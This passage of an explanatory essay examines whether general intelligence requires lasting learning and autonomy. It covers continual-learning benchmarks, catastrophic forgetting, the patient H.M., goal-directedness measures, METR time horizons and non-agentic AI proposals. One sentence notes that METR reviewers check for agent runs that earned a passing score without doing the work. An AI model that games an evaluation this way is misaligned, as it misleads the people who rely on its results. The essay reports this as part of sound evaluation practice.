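This follows from the definition, which in its fuller form covers any skill a human can acquire, though it can look like changing the standard after a system has met it. The games cover a tiny part of that range. Their rules never change, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a fixed goal. A new employee has to learn from colleagues who contradict one another and may not find out for months whether a decision was right. Astra scored much lower on AutomationBench in the same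 month that it got a near-perfect score on the games. The two tests use different standards, but the gap is a reason to doubt that learning games quickly predicts how well a system will do such work.

The refusal does have a drawback. ARC Prize designs each test around whatever people can do and current AI can't, and *ARC-AGI-3* explicitly describes this gap as a moving target. These tests can therefore show that AI lacks some human ability, but they can never show that it has them all.

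ARC Prize now wants to test whether AI can improve itself and innovate in an open-ended way. Faisal reports that the organization's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will set tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. That test would measure something different as well as being harder, because a system could learn very quickly what others have worked out and still never come up with anything itself.

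## Whether learning lasts without retraining

A system can learn a new game within an hour and still have to learn it again the next day, so Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that its learning lasts. Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing earlier ones. An AI system could store such knowledge in its context window, in notes outside the model, or in its weights.

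### Context, notes and weights

An agent might answer questions about an online shop's database. A column called "vrf" shows which reviewers bought the product, but nobody has told the agent this, and it finds out only after several failed queries.

For the rest of the session, the agent can use the discovery through in-context learning. The model splits the text in its window into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers that represents each one's meaning in context. Before producing the next token, it uses an operation called attention to compare the current position with all the earlier ones and draw most heavily on those that seem relevant. When a later question is about genuine buyers, attention picks out the query that worked, and the model writes "vrf" at the first attempt. The model's weights determine how it makes these comparisons, but they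 don't change. After the session, the software discards the stored numbers, and the next session starts with no record of "vrf".

Notes can carry a discovery from one session to the next. The agent writes the meaning of "vrf" in a file, and the harness puts the file into the model's context window next time. When there are too many notes to include every time, the harness searches them and supplies only those that best match the current task, a method called retrieval. The model still learns from its context, so a discovery helps later only if the agent wrote it down and the search finds it.

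Software could instead update the model's weights during use, training it a little after each session on what had happened. The model could then use its knowledge of "vrf" without reading anything or taking up room in the window. But the same weights also produce all its other abilities, so the training could affect those too.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A model with only two weights is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of old skills during new training, comes about. Its output is

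$$y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,$$

and both weights start at 1. It has one skill, which is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). We now train it to answer 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). Since $x_2$ is zero, changing $w_2$ makes no difference to the answer, so training leaves $w_2$ alone and raises $w_1$ from 1 to 3. The model gets the new task right, but it now answers 4 to the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would be right for both tasks, but practice on the new task alone gives the training software no reason to find them.

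Researchers reported in 1989 that neural networks overwrite old knowledge in this way, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight model, alternating between the tasks would eventually bring the weights to 3 and −1. Other methods protect the weights that matter most to old skills, or freeze the old weights and add new ones. Replay is harder for a language model because its old skills include nearly everything it learned in pretraining.

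### Why lasting learning might be essential

Some researchers include learning in their definition of intelligence. Pei Wang defines it as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while working with too little knowledge and too few resources. Bowen Xu's *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) requires only that resources be limited, so ordinary machine learning also counts as intelligent. Xu calls intelligence general when the environment is open, meaning that the problems have no fixed boundaries and regularities the system has relied on may stop holding.

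Xu mainly argues that a skill doesn't show who solved the problem. A calculator gets sums right because its designers worked out how to do them. Xu concludes that a typical machine-learning system is intelligent during training but not when people test it afterwards.

Models with frozen weights can still meet Xu's definition of adaptation, which requires only that a system's performance tend to improve while its environment is fairly stable, and that its internal state change. In-context learning can do both, though only within a session. Lasting memory matters because of the condition about resources, since a system that can't keep everything has to choose sensibly what to forget. Xu also treats the link between intelligence and learning as an axiom, too intuitive to need much defence, so the argument won't persuade anyone who judges a system by what it can do.

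In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building tools with language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated the results 5 out of 10. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they noticed small things and improved. The models picked up his taste within a session, after he had rewritten a few of their paragraphs, but lost it when the session ended.

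Patel argued that better instructions would not solve this. Suppose a saxophone student makes one attempt, leaves at the first mistake, and is replaced by another student who has nothing but written notes on what went wrong. No student would ever learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel had seen something similar in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which condenses long sessions into summaries. It would undo an improvement that had taken effort to make, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

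Patel estimated that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that models don't retain what they learn in use. He thought it would take about a decade to fix this and their other weaknesses.

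### The argument in late 2026

Patel has since changed his forecast much more than his assessment of current AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks AI will soon automate AI research. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still called GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, saying it can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor".

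Patel also named the rapid mastery of unfamiliar video games as a key human advantage. That seems to conflict with the results on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra needed about half as many actions as the median person. The video editor example supports his argument better, because six months of learning an editor's job can't fit into one session the way a new game can.

Learning might last without retraining if context windows were long enough, a possibility that Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, considers but rejects. The argument for it is that developers need to train a model only once for billions of sessions, so inefficient training may not matter as long as the model learns quickly within each session. If an employee takes six months to become useful, the developer could try to fit those six months into the context window.

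The main objection to long windows is the memory they need. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores about 320 kilobytes of attention data for every token in its window. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, which would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights. A thousand hours, or roughly six months of full working days, would need 320 terabytes. Long windows may still work, because text takes far less space and newer methods compress the stored data. But a system would probably have to condense its experience, as people do, instead of keeping all of it.

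### Training on experience

Several methods are meant to move what a model learns during use into its weights. In 2025 Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT built SEAL, which has a model write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes out some of its implications, and is then trained on them. Reinforcement learning rewards material that improves the model's later answers. After this training, a small model answered 47.0% of questions about a passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But its performance on earlier passages fell as updates accumulated.

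On-policy self-distillation uses two versions of the same model. The "teacher" has the record of a long session in its context window, and the "student" does not. The student attempts a task, and at every token the training software compares the probabilities the two versions give to each possible next token. If the teacher gives "vrf" a probability of 90% and the student gives it 5%, training raises the student's probability. Nobody has to judge whether the finished work was right, which is useful in jobs where success is hard to measure. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, the method should avoid overwriting much of what the model has already learned, because it changes the model only as far as the task requires.

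Forgetting seems to be worse in practice. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described his experience in a September discussion, Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to 张's Chinese report, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that catastrophic forgetting appears after a few hundred small updates, whether a model learns by imitation or by on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge.

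Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He and O'Neill could both be right, since O'Neill was describing today's language models, while Sutton has co-founded a company to build a different kind of agent. O'Neill's report is the better guide to what a business could do now.

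Some products already update their models' weights from use. The programming tool Cursor has a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and learns from more than 400 million requests a day which predictions people accept. This works because all the users are teaching it the same thing. Cursor also checks new versions of its Composer model every five hours and releases those that have improved. O'Neill and the other two researchers in the September discussion thought that the interval between model releases might eventually shrink to an hour, and that continual learning would then be solved. Hourly releases would keep models up to date with what their users have in common, but a model released to everyone still wouldn't learn individual preferences, such as how Patel likes his videos cut.

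### Measuring what experience adds

A high score late in a series of tasks doesn't prove that a system has learned, because it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on every task. Their normalised gain is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{with}}-r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{without}}},$$

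where $r$ is the average reward and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible. A system that earns 0.2 without experience and 0.6 with it, out of a possible 1, has gained half of what was available to it.

The "vrf" column comes from one of the six tests, in which a system answers 40 questions about a deliberately confusing database and scores higher for using fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The other tests include playing poker against opponents whose habits are useful to learn, and forecasting disease outbreaks.

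The table shows how much the same models gained with different kinds of memory. "Full history" keeps everything in the context window. The notepad is a file that the model edits itself, Mem0 stores extracted facts and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it revises after each task.

| Model | Full history | Notepad | Mem0 | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% | – | – |
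| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% | 20.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% | – | – |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems, but their table supports this less firmly than they suggest. Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini. Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Systems often persisted in early mistakes despite feedback or kept using outdated facts. The study didn't test any method that updates weights, and its models came out between December 2025 and April 2026, well before Astra.

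*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October, is more like a job. It has 120 series of five assignments. Later assignments build on earlier ones, and a system must pass each one to reach the next. In one series, an engineer's assistant works out which bug fixes an old chip design needs, and eventually writes the warnings for customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments, even with feedback and a second attempt after each failure. It completed 28 of the 120 series, over 59 hours of work.

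The marking is very strict, so this doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn. An assignment has about 27 criteria on average, and a system must meet all of them. If it met each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 58% of assignments. Opus 5 also didn't get steadily worse as the work built up. After passing one assignment in a series, it passed the next in 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of cases at successive steps, although only the series it found easier were left by the end. *Continual Learning Exam* doesn't include a comparison with a system whose memory is wiped between tasks, so we can't tell from its scores how much the retained experience helped.

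Both tests compress months of work into hours or days. *MetaClaw* (2026) covers 44 workdays, during which users' feedback changes the rules, but the workdays are simulated. An employer can learn little from any of these tests about how much an assistant will improve over six months in one office.

### The patient H.M.

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus, and tissue around it, from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Molaison, known for most of his life as H.M., was 27. Afterwards he could hold a sensible conversation and then forget within minutes that it had happened. He formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Yet two years after the operation he scored 112 on an intelligence test, slightly higher than before it. He scored 67 on a memory scale on which 100 is average.

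Few people would say that H.M.'s intelligence had stopped being general, which counts against making lasting memory part of the definition. But his case doesn't show that intelligence can do without learning, because he could still learn within a conversation and so would pass Xu's test of adaptation. He could also learn some lasting skills. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days, though each day he didn't remember having tried it before. A language model with frozen weights can't improve even in this way, although it can use far more information within a session than H.M. could keep in mind.

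H.M. also had 27 years of ordinary learning before his surgery. Someone who had never been able to retain anything would not have learned to speak, let alone to do well on an intelligence test. So a mind seems to need lasting learning to become general and to stay useful as the world changes, but once general, it can lose much of this ability and remain general for the moment. For a language model, pretraining is comparable to H.M.'s first 27 years.

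This works well for tasks that fit into a single session, but less well if the scope includes jobs that take months to learn. H.M. later had a sheltered job mounting cigarette lighters on display cards, and he couldn't describe the work or the place where he did it. Most adults can learn what a particular employer wants, so anyone who counts that as a task has to count lasting learning as part of breadth.

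### Whose memory is the notebook?

H.M. might have coped better with a notebook. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, just as other people would recall it from memory. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking.

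An AI agent's notes can meet these conditions more easily than Otto's. H.M. would have had to remember to open his notebook, whereas a harness can put the notes in front of the model every time. This supports Brockman's view that it makes no difference whether memories are in the weights or in a file. The ten-ability definition of AGI conflicts with that view, and GPT-5 scored zero on it for long-term memory storage. The gain measure used by Asawa and colleagues could settle particular cases, because it only compares how well a system does with and without its experience. By that measure, GPT-5.4's notepad counted as a memory but worked rather poorly.

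If a user has to decide what the agent should remember and correct its notes every week, the user is doing some of the learning.

Notes store facts better than they store skills. A programming agent can save a procedure as code and run it again, so for some of its work a saved note is as good as a learned skill. Musical technique and an editor's sense of timing are much harder to write down. H.M. got better at tracing the star without remembering that he had practised, and a written account of his first attempts would not have improved his tracing.

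## What autonomous goal pursuit is and how it is measured

An assistant that remembered everything its user had taught it would still lack autonomy if it did nothing until the user typed a request. People use the word "autonomy" for at least five different things, and a system can have each one without the next.

- Acting without supervision. A thermostat can run for years with nobody watching it, but it doesn't plan. It compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off.
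- Planning towards a given goal. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, looked many moves ahead, but it judged every move by the chance of winning the whole game and never set itself a smaller target.
- Deriving subgoals. A chatbot asked to plan a week in Rome can divide the job into flights, a hotel and museum tickets, and put them in a sensible order. Without tools it can't book any of them, a contrast that Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, use to separate chatbots from agents.
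- Having effects on the world. A Waymo driverless taxi moves a car through real traffic and works out its own route, but the passenger chooses the destination.
- Adopting goals of one's own. A teenager who decides, against all advice, to become a drummer has done this.

The items on the list aren't successive levels. A toddler, for example, wants many things nobody told it to want, but an adult watches it nearly all the time.

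Most definitions of an AI agent don't require it to set its own goals. Singapore's governance framework of January 2026, which Raji and Bashir quote, describes agents as pursuing a goal that the user defines. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote OpenAI's definition, in which agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which emphasises that the model controls how it does the task. But Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1997 definition requires an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda".

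### Four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) separates several of these properties by rating agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Its autonomy scale is adapted from the one engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | acts only as a person dictates | no goal | no task |
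| 1 | does one task alone | one goal, pursued directly | one task |
| 2 | does several tasks, with a person ready to take over | one goal, needing a complex series of actions | closely related tasks |
| 3 | does most tasks, but a person makes the critical decisions | a few subgoals, pursued directly | several different domains |
| 4 | does everything alone in some circumstances | many subgoals to balance and put in order | most human cognitive domains |
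| 5 | does everything without oversight | generates its own goals | all human cognitive tasks |

The fourth dimension, efficacy, combines how much an agent can change with where it acts. An agent that can only observe is at level 0 in any environment. For other agents, the level works out to the sum of two numbers. The first is 1, 2 or 3 for limited, substantial or near-total effects. The second is 0 if the agent acts inside a simulation, 1 if it acts on the world through people, and 2 if it acts directly on physical things.

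Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at level 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. It chose every move itself, though people started the games and dealt with technical faults. It could affect only the outcome of a game of Go, and it could perform no other task.

AlphaGo's autonomy rating is debatable. AlphaGo does one task alone, which sounds like level 1, and it reaches level 3 only if we divide playing Go into many tasks, most of which it does. Measures of breadth have the same problem, since they also depend on how tasks are counted.

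OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as a leading model for computer use, browsing, software engineering and professional work. An Astra agent with access to someone's files and email would probably also get 3 for autonomy, because it can do most of an assignment while its user makes the critical decisions. It would get 4 for goal complexity and at least 3 for generality, so it could be far more general than AlphaGo at the same level of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel themselves rate a Waymo car higher than the original ChatGPT for autonomy (4 versus 2) but lower for generality (2 versus 3).

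Astra's efficacy is harder to rate because an agent that cancels a real hotel booking through a website acts outside a simulation and without a person to carry out the action, but doesn't touch a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3, treating it as acting mainly through people, with some ability to act directly. That was reasonable for an assistant in 2024, but it fits less well when agents make purchases and send messages themselves.

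The scheme also has no single place for self-set goals. They appear at the top of the goal complexity scale, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that more general agents can set their own objectives across domains. That lets goal-setting back into generality after the separate scales had taken it out. (Whether it belongs there is a question about general intelligence rather than about agents.)

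### When does a system have a goal?

All of this assumes that we can tell whether a system has a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require mental states like ours, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already explained how we might attribute goals without requiring them. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we calculate from the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended. In the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

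A chess player facing a computer normally takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance. The player knows nothing about the code, but expects the computer to take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett argued that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. He considered the objection that a lectern would then qualify, because we could say that it wants to stay where it is. He answered that we learn nothing about the lectern this way that we didn't already know.

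MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a number. Their measure compares predictions based on a supposed goal with random guessing. Here is a simplified version for $n$ separate decisions, each with $k$ options. Let $U(s,a)$ be how well action $a$ serves the supposed goal in situation $s$. Someone who knows only the goal predicts each action with probability

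$$P_\beta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta\,U(s,a)},$$

where $\beta\ge 0$ is how strongly the system is supposed to pursue the goal. At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the prediction concentrates on the best one. If the system actually did $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in situations $s_1,\dots,s_n$, its score is

$$G=\max_{\beta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{P_\beta(a_i\mid s_i)}{1/k}.$$

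Suppose we want to know whether a robot vacuum cleaner is trying to reach its charging dock. We put it at a fork in a corridor 100 times, with the dock on the left in half the trials and on the right in the other half. Let $U$ be 1 for turning towards the dock and 0 for turning away. If the robot turns towards the dock 90 times, the best $\beta$ is about 2.2, which predicts the right turn with a probability of 90%. The score is

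$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.53\text{ bits per decision.}$$

A robot that always found the dock would score 1 bit, the maximum with two options. One that always turned left would score 0, because it would reach the dock only half the time. The lectern also scores 0, because with only one option there is nothing to predict.

Moving the dock matters because the robot that always turns left would have scored a full bit if the dock had always been on the left. It also scores a full bit in the original trials if the supposed goal is "go left". If we can invent a goal after watching the behaviour, we can make almost any consistent system look goal-directed, so we have to choose the candidate goals beforehand or keep them simple. Because the measure depends only on behaviour, Ned Block's table of ready-made replies could also score as well as a person. Dennett's critics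 would say that a goal has to be something inside the system that causes the behaviour.

The measure is also hard to apply to a language model doing a task. The vacuum cleaner had two options, but an agent writing an email has more possible messages than anyone could list, and someone would have to judge how well each one served the goal. MacDermott and colleagues' experiments used a small grid world.

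### METR's time horizon

Most tests of current agents assign a goal and record whether the agent achieves it. A failure is ambiguous, because the agent may have lacked the skill or pursued something else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best known of these tests. The test measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts.

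METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt the tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, with tools but no help. Reviewers look for runs in which it got a passing score without doing the work. Finally METR fits a curve of the form

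$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ (no relation to the one above) is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the agent should complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour ones.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may do much better or worse on any one of them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, so someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

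*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. In January Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March that seemed much too low. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

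The warning was overdue, because the range for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to tell strong models apart. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31, and the human times for many of the longest are estimated rather than measured. The horizons also depend on modelling choices. In a March note, METR (2026) found that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10–15%.

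Outsiders have found larger effects. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR ignores people's failed attempts when it times a task. Including them raises the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that defeats many experts is harder than the successful experts' times suggest. Systematic errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon. The trend could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that hasn't been tested.

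Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

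### From tidy tasks to real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and software can check the results. In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the difficulty of measuring these capabilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of their designs for new AI tests useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

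OpenAI has measured its agents on work that its employees gave them. According to Newsroom America, the agents did worse on this work than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about what the gap means.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% success, time horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models. The ratio is 133 against the strongest model available on 1 September, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

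The ratios are less reliable than they look, because Naam's METR figures are extrapolated from another index of benchmark results, not measured on METR's tasks. Some real assignments are also impossible to finish as written. If one in five is impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed more than 80% of the time, whatever the task length. Some gap is still to be expected, because real work is, as Naam points out, far messier than benchmark tasks, and METR had already found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its own suite.

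METR's and OpenAI's figures both measure how well agents pursue goals that people assign, but not how well they decide which problems are worth working on. The figures also don't measure how much supervision an agent needs. An agent that can finish a task alone may still need supervision, because a researcher who can't tell which of its results are good has to check all of them.

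## Is autonomy part of general intelligence?

People who define AGI disagree about whether it has to be autonomous. OpenAI's Charter requires "highly autonomous systems", and Kriuk goes further by requiring systems that form their own goals. Morris and colleagues conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy".

People disagree partly because they mean different kinds of autonomy. Suppose a company asks its bookkeeper to get the accounts ready for an audit.

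- Sustained pursuit is the ability to pursue a given goal over many steps. The bookkeeper shows it by spending three weeks tracing receipts and correcting errors without asking what to do next.
- Initiative is the disposition to act when nobody has asked. Along the way, the bookkeeper notices that a supplier's prices have crept up and starts looking for a cheaper one.
- Self-set goals are final goals that someone adopts for themselves. After the audit, the bookkeeper resigns to open a bakery.

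A person can be very good at finishing long jobs but never start one without being asked. So even if general intelligence requires sustained pursuit, it doesn't follow that it also requires initiative or self-set goals.

### The argument from achieving goals

The simplest argument for including autonomy has three steps.

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, as Legg and Hutter define it.
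2. In some environments, nobody can achieve the goal without acting, exploring and choosing subgoals.
3. A system that can't do these things therefore fails in part of any wide scope, so it is not fully general.

Step 2 is hard to deny. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so a player has to work out the goal by trying things. Negotiating a lease also takes more than one message, because the best reply depends on what the landlord says.

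Step 1 is easier to reject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge, and treats the pursuit of goals as a separate property. By that definition, a system could be extremely intelligent and never achieve anything. Step 3 also needs a scope that includes action. Exams in every university subject would cover a broad scope, but a system could get full marks on them just by answering questions. People who talk about human-level AI, however, usually include ordinary jobs in the scope, and most jobs involve projects that take days or weeks.

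With that kind of scope, the argument shows that general intelligence requires sustained pursuit of goals, but not that it requires initiative or self-set goals. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment prompts the agent on every turn and determines what counts as a reward. AIXI gets the highest possible score without starting anything unprompted or choosing a final goal.

### Do agents also think better?

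In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that AGI could be a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete such tools, partly because agents will be more useful and partly because they will be more intelligent.

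The argument from usefulness is that waiting for people to make decisions slows work down. If those decisions take half the time in a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. People also want results more than advice. As Branwen puts it, we want to be at our destination more than we want good directions from Google Maps.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more from data it chooses. Suppose an engineer wants to find which of 1,000 temperatures is the first at which a material fails. If the engineer must choose every test in advance, it takes 999 tests to be sure of finding it. If each test can depend on the last, the engineer can start in the middle, discard half the range after each test, and find the temperature in at most ten. Branwen gives many real examples, such as medical trials that stop early once the results are clear, and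 argues that the same methods can be used to choose what a neural network trains on and how long it spends computing an answer.

This is a good argument for choosing steps one at a time, but a tool can also do that if a person carries them out. The engineer could ask the tool which temperature to try, run the test, report the result and ask again, and would still need only ten tests. This would be slower, but each test would provide just as much information.

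Branwen also counts choices inside the computation as a kind of action. In a language model, for example, the attention operation selects which parts of the input to weight most heavily. That may be a reasonable use of the word "action", but a chatbot that only answers questions has attention too. So this part of the argument can't show that such a system would be less intelligent.

There is also a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, in which case it performs as well as a tool, and it can do better whenever acting helps. This seems right, but it only compares agents with tools. A doctor with a laboratory can do more than a doctor without one, but that doesn't make the second doctor's intelligence narrow.

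### Autonomy as a choice about deployment

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their grid of AGI levels and give it a separate scale, which describes how people and an AI system divide the work. The last column shows how capable they expected a system to be before people would be likely to use it at each level of autonomy.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
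| 0: No AI | a person does everything | sketching with a pencil | – |
| 1: Tool | a person controls the task and hands over routine parts | a grammar checker | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | both work as equals and agree on goals | training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
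| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the work | AI-led scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | a personal assistant that works alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still decide which level to use. Even if fully self-driving cars were everywhere, a learner would need an ordinary car for the driving test. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and allow it to work only as a consultant.

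*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this by keeping an agent's capability fixed and changing only the user's role. The user always asks for help understanding the effect of generative AI on the American economy. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who directs the work, and at the highest, an observer who watches it.

Initiative is particularly easy to add. A developer can set a timer that prompts the model every hour to check whether anything needs doing. The system will then act without a request from its user, but it won't be able to solve any new kind of problem, so it would be odd to say that the timer had made its intelligence more general. Whether the model answers sensibly does depend on its intelligence, but we could test this without the timer by asking it once.

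Sustained pursuit of a goal is an ability, which permission to work alone doesn't give a system. Morris and colleagues partly recognise this when they write that the collaborator, expert and agent levels may work well only if a system can judge when to ask for help and what other people are thinking. They count both abilities towards generality. Their separate scale of autonomy therefore shows that a general system needn't be left to act alone, but not that a system unable to work through a long task could be general.

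### General competence from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which separate services each do a specific task. Most earlier studies of superintelligence had imagined a single mind with goals. According to Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, each service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A typical request would be "Translate this contract by noon for no more than £5."

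Drexler argues that a large collection of such services can handle new kinds of jobs, even if each service is narrow, because existing services can build the ones that are missing. In Drexler's view, research and development is itself a collection of tasks, such as designing, training and testing a system, and AI can automate those too. In the slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence". Agents are still available as one kind of product, but in a passage that the EA Forum quotes, Drexler denies that they are a "natural or necessary engine of progress".

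If this worked, it would be a strong case against requiring initiative or self-set goals. People would decide what they wanted, and the services would supply it, however unfamiliar the task. But the services would still have to work together toward a goal over time, because developing a new service takes many steps and they have to change course when a test fails. Some requests, such as making as much money as possible, also have no natural end, so somebody would first have to break them into a series of smaller ones.

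### An AI that only explains and predicts

Drexler allows some services to be agents, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to build a highly intelligent system that isn't an agent. They divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program trained only to estimate the probability of each outcome has no such preference.

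The proposed Scientist AI has two components. A world model generates causal theories and estimates how probable each one is given the data. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. It keeps no memory between questions. Each question should have only one correct probability, so the system can't select a response for its effect on people.

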